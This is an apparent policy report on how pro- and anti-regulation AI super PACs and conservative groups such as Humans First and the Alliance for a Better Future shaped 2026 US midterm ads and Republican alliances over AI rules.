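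He gave less than 1 percent of what the network had raised. But NDTV Profit calls him the network's only named Democratic funder, and having one can help a group that wants to pass a national law with bipartisan votes.

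## Writing the advertisements

Unusually, both sides argued about AI in front of voters in the Bores race. In other races, the two networks "largely shied away" from ads that mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. They ran ads about Trump, immigration, drug prices and jobs instead.

### Ten ads

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, analyzes more than 300 online video campaigns. The table covers only ten ads whose wording or subject appeared in press reports. "No" means the published wording does not mention AI.

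| Ad | Paid for by | Mentions AI | Messenger or image | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public First's side** | | | | |
| For Celeste Maloy (R, Utah) | Defending Our Values PAC | No | President Trump | Loyalty to Trump |
| For Manny Rutinel and against Shannon Bird (D, Colorado) | Latino Victory Fund, which received $2 million from Public First Action | No | Rutinel as an immigrant's son | Immigration and policing |
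| For Marsha Blackburn (R, Tennessee) | Public First Action | Yes | Blackburn as a legislator | Child safety, Trump's AI framework |
| For Alex Bores (D, New York) | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Yes | Bores as a computer engineer | Holding big technology companies accountable |
| **Leading the Future's side** | | | | |
| For Chris Gober (R, Texas) | American Mission | No | Gober as a "MAGA warrior" | Trump, China, living costs |
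| For Jessica Steinmann (R, Texas) | American Mission | No | Steinmann as a fighter for Texans | Police, living costs, "innovation" |
| For Ben McAdams (D, Utah) | Think Big | No | McAdams as an opponent of MAGA | Resistance to Trump |
| For Val Hoyle (D, Oregon) | Leading the Future network | No | Hoyle as someone who "doesn't back down" | Drug companies, local jobs |
| Against Bores, December 2025 | Think Big | Yes | Bores as an Albany politician | Bureaucracy, jobs, Sam Bankman-Fried |
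| Against Bores, early 2026 | Think Big | No | Bores as a former Palantir employee | Immigration enforcement |

This report infers who sponsored the Hoyle ad. The Los Angeles Times attributed the ad to one of the two networks, and Hoyle does not appear in Public First's filings.

Reporters probably chose these ads because they were striking, so the proportion that mention AI is not a reliable estimate for the groups' ads overall. All three ads that mention AI concern Blackburn or Bores, who had both sponsored AI bills. Maloy and Rutinel had also worked on AI legislation, but the ads about them did not mention AI.

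Public First's nonprofit may have had a legal reason to be more direct than its super PACs. The tax rules favor policy education, and an ad about a bill is easier to count as that. Super PACs don't have this incentive and can write about whatever wins votes. The nonprofit's Tennessee ad supported Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and her TRUMP America AI Act, according to Axios. Its issue ad in northern New Jersey opened with AI-generated women on social media, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (Currier, 2026).

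### Speaking each party's language

The Maloy ad quoted Trump saying she "will never let you down." Public First told the Los Angeles Times that it supported her as "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation, but the ad's published wording contained nothing about that work.

Quoting Trump was normal for a Republican ad. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that more than 70 percent of pro-Republican ads in House and Senate races mentioned him. Maloy had opposed the White House on preemption, and quoting Trump's praise may also have made it harder for a primary opponent to call her disloyal.

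Leading the Future's ads appealed to both supporters and opponents of Trump. In Texas, its Republican committee promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative," while in Utah its Democratic committee told voters they could trust McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA." Separate committees for each party made this easier, and few voters would have seen both ads.

The Gober ad came closest to mentioning AI when it praised "American technology investment" as a way to defeat China. It also claimed that Gober, as a lawyer, had defended Trump "against the radical left." Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called this "not exactly true," because his client had been Elon Musk's pro-Trump super PAC. In a press release, Leading the Future (2025) described its first ads as support for candidates who champion American leadership in artificial intelligence,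 but Texans could not learn this purpose from the ad itself.

In Colorado, a Google ad from Latino Victory Fund accused Shannon Bird of voting for "police cooperation with ICE and raids on schools and hospitals." ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. As Transformer explained, Bird had only voted against a state ban on such cooperation, but the ad presented this as support for raids. The ad also called Rutinel "the proud son of a Latina immigrant" and said the fight was personal to him. Public First says Latino Victory Fund chose the ads, which did not appear to focus on AI.

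### The ads about Bores

Think Big's first attack ad, in December 2025, was openly about AI policy. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* reproduces much of the text from the *Washington Post*. The committee said that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules." It predicted lost jobs and less innovation, and said the bill would "fail to keep people safe."

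The last charge is surprising coming from opponents of a safety law. The ad also mentioned "our kids" and called for a national policy for "safe AI." Leading the Future apparently expected New Yorkers to want protection from AI and tried to persuade them that Bores was the wrong person to provide it.

The ad also said that groups funded by the "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores. Popular Information called this inaccurate and traced the claim to donations from people connected with effective altruism. But the Los Angeles Times later reported that Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in his first Assembly race in 2022. The claim had some basis, although the present tense suggested that Bankman-Fried's money was still helping Bores after the fraud conviction.

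By January, Think Big was attacking Bores over immigration instead. It spent $326,000 on a television and online ad about his work at Palantir, which has contracts with ICE, according to City & State (2026). Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements, but the committee refused to back down. Its mailings and text messages urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE." Bores pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's donors.

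Leading the Future has not publicly explained the switch, but the law it first attacked was popular. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of respondents supported the RAISE Act. Linking the law's sponsor to Trump's deportations probably seemed more promising in a Democratic primary.

Public First's side kept AI in at least some of its ads. Jobs and Democracy PAC told voters that Bores, as a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law to "hold big tech accountable." Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials during one break in a televised debate were about Bores. Think Big's ad called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In the next ad, which supported him, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors." Another presented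 him as a champion of the working class.

Supporters of Bores also tried to make AI safety less abstract. In *Objection*, a newsletter by a Manhattan public defender, Orlins connected the RAISE Act to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which has responded that Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Orlins complained that words like "alignment" and "existential" had obscured what can happen to real people.

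Raine's case is moving, and most parents would understand it at once. But it fits the RAISE Act poorly, because Bores wrote that bill to prevent large-scale disasters. A voter persuaded by it might reasonably want strict rules for chatbots that minors use, which would require a different law.

### Why an AI committee would avoid AI

Leading the Future copied its approach from the crypto industry, whose ads seldom mentioned crypto. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended the approach in a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, saying the committee was "trying to be helpful in a campaign rather than talking about their own issue." Murphy is not a spokesman for the group, but his explanation makes sense. A Republican primary voter in Texas is more likely to support Gober for his loyalty to Trump than for his views on federal AI standards.

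Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said in February that the debate over AI was still at an early stage and would develop over future elections, according to Political Bytes (2026). At the time, the network's ads in Illinois praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

The industry also had reason to avoid mentioning AI in its ads. The Texas Tribune noted that most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. An ad that praised a candidate for supporting the AI industry could easily have lost her votes. The Steinmann ad used the phrase "American innovation," which avoided that risk.

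Public First had a different problem. Voters mostly agreed with it but seldom thought of AI when choosing a candidate. Brad Carson told The Verge, in an interview copied by TechYes, that many voters may not bring up AI themselves, but "if you introduce the idea of AI" and connect it to prices or jobs, those concerns are "very salient." A 30-second ad has little time to make that connection because it also has to introduce a candidate.

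Some candidates may also have preferred not to discuss AI. In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to "steer clear of talking about AI." He cited this as an example of the fear that AI money creates. Party leaders could also have given this advice because other subjects were winning more votes.

### The polls behind the messages

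Carson's figure of more than 80 percent support for AI rules probably came from a September 2025 Gallup poll. In that poll, 80 percent of respondents wanted officials to keep safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

The end of the question makes the result stronger, because people supported rules after hearing about a drawback. The phrase "AI safety and data security" makes the result less precise, because someone worried only about stolen passwords could agree. The question was also about maintaining rules in general, so the result is weak evidence of support for any of the specific laws that Public First wanted.

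Surveys by the Pew Research Center supported the network's belief that the issue of AI could appeal to both parties. In results released in November 2025, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a June 2025 survey, more than half of Americans said AI posed a high risk to society, according to Slashdot's summary of the *Washington Post*. These questions did not measure whether AI would change anyone's vote.

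In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about AI, the pollster David Shor reported that the issue's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. In posts quoted by TheZvi, he said 80 percent of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss within ten years, and 64 percent thought the same about a threat to humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China.

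Even then, Shor ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. The quoted posts do not include the sample size or full questions, so the exact rank is uncertain. Campaigns have long run ads about crime, so a middling rank does not make a subject useless for advertising, but it does explain why a strategist who could buy only one ad might choose the cost of living. At the end of October, polls still showed that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

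The September jump also came too late to affect most of these ads, which ran in primaries that ended before the fall. As the public turned against the industry, the networks responded mainly by buying fewer ads for candidates.

### What the silence costs

A voter who chose Maloy because Trump praised her expressed no opinion about AI, and neither did a Coloradan who chose Rutinel because of immigration. Both candidates had worked on AI legislation, so their nominations may be all that Public First needed from those primaries. But a skeptical member of Congress could fairly ask how many of their voters knew about that work.

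Leading the Future has the same difficulty with Gober and McAdams. Even Bores's defeat is hard to read as a verdict on AI rules. Many of the ads against him were about ICE, and Micah Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

Either network could have gathered better evidence by testing its messages in the field. For example, Defending Our Values PAC could have shown an ad about Maloy's AI record to a random half of the households on its mailing list and the Trump ad to the rest, then surveyed both groups. Campaigns run such tests privately. Legislators would have learned from a published test whether supporting AI safeguards helps a Republican in a primary. The test would have cost little compared with the $1 million spent on the race.

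An ad has to identify its sponsor, but the names "Jobs and Democracy PAC," "Defending Our Values PAC," "American Mission" and "Think Big" also give no hint that AI is the reason for the spending. The Texas Tribune wrote that the groups had "shrouded their connections to the industry" with such names. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC with labor money, does have a word in its name that people use for AI rules.

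Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, made a similar complaint about Fairshake's ads, which it said hid the sponsors' "toxic political goals from the public." The group was warning about Leading the Future, but its complaint about hidden goals also applies to Public First, even if Public First's goals are sympathetic.

Viewers can find the purpose behind an ad with some effort, though few will try after seeing a 30-second commercial. Google's Ads Transparency Center, which Koltai used, lets anyone search for a committee and watch its political ads. A search on the FEC's website shows who gives the committee money.

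Murphy's defense, that the committee wanted to help its candidate, is a good reason to choose a popular subject, but it does not explain why the names omit AI. Jobs and Democracy PAC could have run the same ads under a name that included AI, though voters' dislike of AI money might have made the help less welcome.

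## Winning Republican and conservative allies

Some Republicans have argued for AI rules much more openly than the campaign ads did. Many of them are conservative populists, meaning Republicans and allied groups who distrust large technology companies and want AI rules that protect families, workers and state authority. Few of their arguments start from the catastrophic risks that first worried AI safety researchers. Because their reasons differ, they favor different laws, and a concession that satisfies one may do nothing for another.

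### Why some Republicans want rules

Some Republicans and conservatives who support AI rules are concerned about protecting children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was a teacher and school counselor for more than 20 years. In the summer of 2025, she heard that Congress might ban state AI rules for a decade. Texas had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI, and its legislature would not meet again for two years. Paxton wants Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state," but she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that it was important "that we don't beta-test on our kids." Janet Kelly, who runs a conservative coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future, told Macias (2026) in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* that AI could be "something that propels kids into the future or something that causes harm to them." Senator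 Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican in this group, sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act.

Protecting children is probably the most popular conservative argument. It is also the easiest to address without changing how companies test their most powerful models. A Republican who worries mainly about how chatbots affect teenagers could vote for the FRONTIER Act and give up very little, because the act leaves state protections for minors in place.

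Concerns about job losses are harder to address with a separate clause in an AI safety bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Trump supporters in September 2025 that the goal of the AI revolution was to replace "the farmer, the assembly line man, the construction worker." Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has warned listeners of his *War Room* podcast about mass job losses for more than a year, according to Axios. A model can pass every safety test and still put people out of work, so conservatives with this worry need policies that favor tools for workers over replacements for them. Few AI safety bills contain such policies.

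Some conservatives object on religious grounds to building superhuman AI at all. Joe Allen, a writer who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon." Gold, in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, describes him traveling the country to give sermons about the technology. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI attributes much of the unease on the right to the belief that God made people in his image and that they are "not to be superseded by anything else." Testing can't resolve this objection, because a superhuman machine that worked perfectly would still supersede people. Not all religious conservatives go so far. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, as long as it did so "responsibly."

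Other Republicans object to Washington taking power from the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, then called the provision "a violation of state rights." She also argued that it "is not what President Trump ran on," as Salon (2025) reported. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens."

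Unlike most safety groups, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, according to Keith. His own bill covered the largest models, but he says states stepped in because Congress had not acted. Safety groups could see a strict federal law as a victory even if it replaced state laws. Brad Carson has called preemption natural in that case, though the governors who signed Sanders' letter might disagree.

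Many of these people distrust the technology companies. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," Bannon said on the night the moratorium failed. Hawley complained in September that AI, as companies were developing it, would give more power to people who already had the most. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, called David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, "a representative of Big Tech whose interests are fundamentally misaligned with the base" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). This distrust helps safety groups, but it can hurt them when someone asks about their own donors. In Utah, Phil Lyman used the same distrust against Celeste Maloy, the candidate who wanted AI rules.

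Both sides of the party cite China. Sacks argues that the United States will win the AI race by keeping regulation light. Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur who chairs the Alliance for a Better Future, replied in its launch statement, "We cannot beat China by copying China's values" (Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*). Which side is right depends largely on whether safety rules would delay American companies long enough for Chinese ones to catch up.

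Export controls on chips slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, and the cost falls on chipmakers such as Nvidia. That is probably why the controls attract Republicans like Pete Ricketts who might hesitate over a domestic licensing law. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of a large Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, the resulting scandal set off the bipartisan push for stricter controls in the defense bill.

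### The 99 to 1 vote

In the summer of 2025, nearly everyone who held one of these objections opposed the moratorium. The House had passed it on party lines inside a budget bill. Senators cannot filibuster that kind of bill, so Republicans, who held 53 seats, could pass it alone. But if four Republicans joined the Democrats, they could remove the moratorium.

Hawley was one of the first to promise to fight the moratorium. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also rebelled, according to Woolf. Blackburn tried to make a deal with Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly supported the moratorium. Their version would have lasted five years instead of ten, with limited exemptions. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in offering the amendment that removed the whole provision.

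The margin exaggerates how many Republican senators opposed the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, recalled that "Everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." By then, supporters of the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it, and only one senator did. The result could have been the same with four firm Republican opponents or forty. The vote also didn't require senators to support any AI regulation. It is better evidence that a few Republican senators, pushed by conservative media and governors, could defeat something the technology industry badly wanted.

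In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Brad Littlejohn, a conservative policy writer at the think tank American Compass, recalls a "motley band" of conservative policy people who met in a group chat on the messaging app Signal to fight the moratorium. He credits them with a "non-trivial role" in the victory, which seems fair, though the governors and Bannon had much larger audiences. In spring 2026, he still thought conservative AI policy had room for "at least a couple dozen" people.

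### Preemption after the vote

The Trump administration kept trying to limit state AI laws, at first mostly without Congress.

| Date | Attempt | Republicans who resisted or took another course | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order on lawsuits against states and withheld broadband money | Florida governor Ron DeSantis backed a state AI "bill of rights" | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
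| February 2026 | White House letter against Utah's HB 286 | Fiefia, the sponsor | The bill died; Fiefia plans to reintroduce it |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | The Alliance for a Better Future wanted stronger protections | Not a statute |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | Fiefia and other state lawmakers signed a letter against it | A narrower bill followed |
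| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | None reported | Not a statute |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor | Fiefia criticized its preemption provision | The Democratic sponsor wants to let stronger state laws survive |

The administration had some effect without a new statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The expense of two lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to accept a weaker law, though it may also have had other reasons to rewrite a law that businesses disliked.

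Utah is a clearer case, because both sides were Republican. After HB 286 passed a House committee without opposition, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill advanced no further. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, counted at least two White House attempts to stop state bills restricting AI to protect children, this one and another in Florida.

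Soon after defying the White House on AI, Fiefia won the June Republican primary for a Utah state Senate seat. He beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, Broadband Breakfast reported. Republican voters in the district were evidently willing to promote him despite the dispute, but without a poll, it's impossible to tell how many knew about it or cared.

By August, more Republicans supported regulation, though mostly of data centers. The party's Senate campaign committee called data centers "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" in an internal memo, according to Semafor reporting cited in Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*. Texas governor Greg Abbott promised to audit technology companies' use of the electric grid and to work on repealing their tax breaks. A growing number of Republican candidates called for "guardrails"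 on data centers but did not support a moratorium on building them.

Critics called this shift cynical, and some of these candidates were still taking money from people who profited from data centers. Whatever their motives, legislators who want lower electric bills do not necessarily support independent tests of dangerous models, so safety groups should be careful about counting every Republican who uses the word "guardrails" as an ally.

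### Sacks, Trump and Innovation Council Action

Sacks was the White House AI and crypto adviser until early 2026 and now chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. According to Fortune (2025), he mainly argues that regulation would hold the country back in its race with China. In November 2025 he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession. A year later, when AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown, he objected that this would lead to regulatory capture, in which companies control the agencies meant to oversee them. Conservatives who distrust large companies might find this argument persuasive. Sacks also accuses effective altruists of funding much of the hostility to AI.

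Trump has mostly taken the same side. He presents AI as a contest with one winner. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* quotes him declaring that "America is going to win it." In May 2026 the prevailing view in the White House was still that regulation should be light and most state AI laws should be eliminated. Some officials supported testing models but did not want them to need government approval. By summer the administration had become somewhat more willing to intervene. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* mentions export controls on models the government considered dangerous.

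The White House also wanted political money spent only on Trump's behalf. In October 2025, NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy with Leading the Future because it supported Democrats as well as Republicans. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit announced in late March 2026, seemed to be the kind of group the White House wanted. Its leader, Taylor Budowich, had been Trump's deputy chief of staff and had founded MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. Sacks welcomed the group, which planned to spend more than $100 million on the midterms.

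Budowich told Fox News that the group would support policymakers who stood with Trump and "hold accountable the ones who don't." For this purpose, it had developed a scorecard ranking members of Congress by their support for Trump's AI agenda. It would not name its donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* also found pages, since taken offline, on which the group had called concerns about AI safety and job losses "hoaxes."

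Most of the money never appeared in public. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a June search of federal and state records found no election spending. On April 29, an officer filed to dissolve the nonprofit but canceled the request 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a related committee, Innovation Council PAC. A video the group had posted praising American AI companies had 15 views. A spokesperson said that reports of its planned spending were still accurate and had never depended on that PAC.

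Three days after the election, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that the PAC had closed without raising or spending any money. He also found no gifts to other PACs. A Utah filing named two executives of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded, as directors of the nonprofit. Craft replied that it was not a donor and that its employees could serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The third director appears to be a fundraiser who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relationships.

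The group has since registered a lobbyist, and it sponsored an AI event with Breitbart News in August, so it may still matter in Congress. But Republicans who broke with Trump on AI in 2026 did not face $100 million in spending by his allies, so Maloy's victory, for instance, doesn't show that a Republican would survive such a campaign. Legislators might have feared the scorecard in the spring, when nobody knew that the money would not arrive, but no one has reported a case.

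### The Alliance for a Better Future

On the other side of the party, members of Littlejohn's Signal group kept talking after the Senate vote. In September 2025 they met to plan for the next attempt at preemption. They agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection," meaning Congress could override state AI laws only to the extent that it passed strong protections of its own. Until then, they would help states pass laws such as age limits for AI companions. Littlejohn, Estes and others decided they needed an organization to do this.

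The Alliance for a Better Future launched on March 23, 2026, three days after the White House published its framework. Its members included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Kelly, the chief executive, said that technology companies were spending millions to "give AI companies regulatory and legal amnesty," according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Heritage was a well-known member, and its support made it harder for Sacks to dismiss every supporter of AI rules as a progressive.

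Littlejohn describes the group's policies under three headings. For families, it wants to hold companies responsible for harm to children and give parents more control. On the economy, it favors AI that adds to human labor and opposes making workers "train their own replacements." The third heading, "American AI the American Way," covers national security, federalism and democratic control of the technology. This could include tests of dangerous models, but the launch gave more attention to children, with a video featuring parents who had testified to Congress about chatbots that hurt their children.

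The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying, advertising and public education. The case of Innovation Council Action is a good reason not to treat a planned budget as money spent. Neither Axios' report nor Littlejohn's account of the founding names a donor, though Littlejohn thanks his employer, American Compass, for supporting his work on the project, so part of the early help came as staff time. With no donor named in either source, the Alliance is open to the same questions about its funders as Public First Action, while its opponents have millions from named billionaires.

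Its launch poll, by the Republican firm OnMessage, found that 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. The choice was easy, and few candidates would say they want no restrictions. Republican legislators would have learned more from a question that compared two real bills.

"No preemption without protection" is close to the bargain that Anthropic and Carson have described. The Alliance and Public First could still disagree over a particular bill, because they would judge the strength of its protections differently. A law with strict age checks but no audits of frontier models might satisfy much of the Alliance, but Public First could object that it left out what many of its donors gave money for.

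### Humans First

Humans First has closer known ties to AI safety organizations than any other conservative group. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, helped create it. In 2025 Joe Allen met CAIS leaders Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, and they began to discuss a popular movement. Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a startup loan. Amy Kremer, its chair, said that summer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but she declined to give the amount.

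CAIS staff also helped find the leader by asking Steinhauser and others who could organize conservatives. Steinhauser recommended Kremer, an early organizer of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She had also helped get the permit for the Trump rally before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but did not take part in the attack. Her record put her loyalty to Trump beyond dispute, though some Republicans who prefer free markets to populism saw that record as a reason to stay away.

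The group first tried to include both parties, with a conservative wing under Kremer and a progressive one under another organizer. It launched in March, but this arrangement ended in April, when Humans First announced that it would be purely conservative. "Our lexicon is different, the way we operate, the way we work," Kremer told the Washington Examiner in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In Transformer's view, criticism from Trump's allies of the group's origins also played a significant role. Allen, who wanted a movement outside the parties, left.

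Public First avoided this problem by keeping its Republican and Democratic committees separate from the start. Donors and strategists can work with people from the other party more easily than activists can. Voters who come to a rally against AI companies may not want to stand beside people they have opposed for ten years.

In May, Humans First organized a letter to Trump signed by more than 60 of his supporters, including more than 30 pastors, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). It called for an executive order requiring safety tests of the most powerful models before release. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon told Axios. In seeking government approval, some of Trump's most loyal supporters went well beyond Public First Action, the best-funded safety group, which lists transparency,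 chip controls and state authority as its main demands.

The signatures also show how few people connected the two movements. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Bannon, Kremer and Toscano alongside Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years. Steinhauser had helped recruit the woman who organized the letter. Much of the cooperation might stop if he and a few others moved to other work.

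Humans First then turned to data centers. It held a national day of protest in July and planned a bus tour for September. At a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer found Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. None of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop a data center in their town, and the group had set the date for the protest. Slower construction might slow AI development a little, but these protesters had not signed up to support tests for advanced models.

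### How deep the alliance goes

CAIS's loan to Humans First is the only documented case here of an AI safety organization paying to start a conservative one. CAIS also provided staff and advice. Other groups cooperated with conservatives more loosely. Americans for Responsible Innovation worked toward the same result as Hawley on the moratorium, and its spokesman later praised him for wanting to "burn this proposal to the ground." Public First Action paid for ads that promoted Blackburn's bills and praised Hawley. Such ads can reward politicians who already agree with the group, but they don't commit anyone to supporting the next bill.

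Allen illustrates the limits of such alliances. He has worked with CAIS and shares its opposition to building superhuman AI, but he was never convinced that AI would destroy humanity. He calls people who expect that "doomers" and thinks their warnings are exaggerated, though compelling enough to start a movement. Someone with these views can be a reliable partner on a letter, but would be less reliable in a negotiation where safety groups had to choose between stronger audits and a ban on AI companions for children.

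Bills create more lasting ties because sponsors have to agree on wording and defend it together. The Blackburn amendment and the FRONTIER Act each had sponsors from both parties. The Blackburn amendment stopped what advocates saw as a bad outcome, while the FRONTIER Act would have taken away state powers that many of them wanted to keep. Conservative populists and AI safety groups did not write and pass a law together in either case.

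This may be too much to expect after little more than a year. Coalitions in Congress often consist of people who want the same vote for different reasons. One senator may support testing because of China, and another because of fear of human extinction. Such a coalition can divide when its opponents offer a trade. A federal law that overrode state laws but included a child-safety clause would tempt the Alliance's members more than Public First's, while one that overrode them with strong safety rules would tempt Public First's members more.

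### What Kelly's memo means for a bipartisan strategy

After the midterms, Kelly, a Republican, wrote in a memo that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans on AI. She had a reason to publicize this, since it helps her persuade Republicans that Trump's position is costing them votes. Democratic strategists made the same claim. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more AI regulation, called the issue "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign and said Trump had since given Democrats the lead, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

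The finding is about parties and does not mean that Republican voters oppose AI rules. In an AI Policy Institute poll that Kremer likes to cite, 77 percent of Republicans wanted guardrails, compared with 82 percent of Democrats. The parties could still split over AI safety, which is a danger for a bipartisan group. If Democrats campaign as the party of AI safety, some Republicans will try to catch up, as many did on data centers in August. Others may vote against safety rules because they see them as a Democratic cause.

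Some of Public First's Republican ads, including the one for Maloy, left out the candidate's record on AI and so did little to prevent this. Public First Action's later ads for Republicans who backed AI safeguards were better suited to the problem Kelly described. The network could also point to DeSantis, who has distanced himself from Trump on AI and may run for president in 2028.

A safety group that responded to Kelly's finding by working only with Democrats would struggle to get a bill passed, even though Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override him. A few China hawks and child-safety advocates might supply those four votes, but an override would require many more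 Republicans to oppose their own president on AI.

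## Testing whether the groups escaped the effective-altruism label

Since late 2025, people close to Trump have claimed that effective altruists manufactured the alarm about AI and are paying for the campaign to regulate it. Republicans who consider voting for AI rules also have to answer that charge. Public First had some protection because its founders are two former congressmen who built their careers outside the movement. Five tests can show an outsider how well that protection worked: where the groups' money comes from, who runs and advises them, what reporters call them, whether opponents use the effective-altruism label, and whether voters and politicians act on it.

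### What counts as a tie

People who say a group has "ties to effective altruism" may mean very different things. They may mean that a donor calls himself an effective altruist, that an employee once worked for one of the movement's organizations, or that two groups depend on the same foundation. They may also mean only that someone shares an opinion with many effective altruists, such as the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

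Membership would be the best evidence of a group's ties to effective altruism, but the movement has no official leader or spokesperson who could confirm it. Past jobs are easier to document but less informative about what a person believes now. A shared funder can influence two groups even if their employees never meet. Shared opinions about the dangers of AI prove very little, because very few of the people who hold them can be effective altruists. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

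### Donors

The *New York Times*, which learned about Public First from anonymous sources in November 2025, reported that those helping to plan the network included "allied donors who are loosely tied to the effective altruism movement," according to Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*. The *Times* also linked three billionaires to the effort: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A representative told Gizmodo that Moskovitz and his philanthropic organizations were not funding it.

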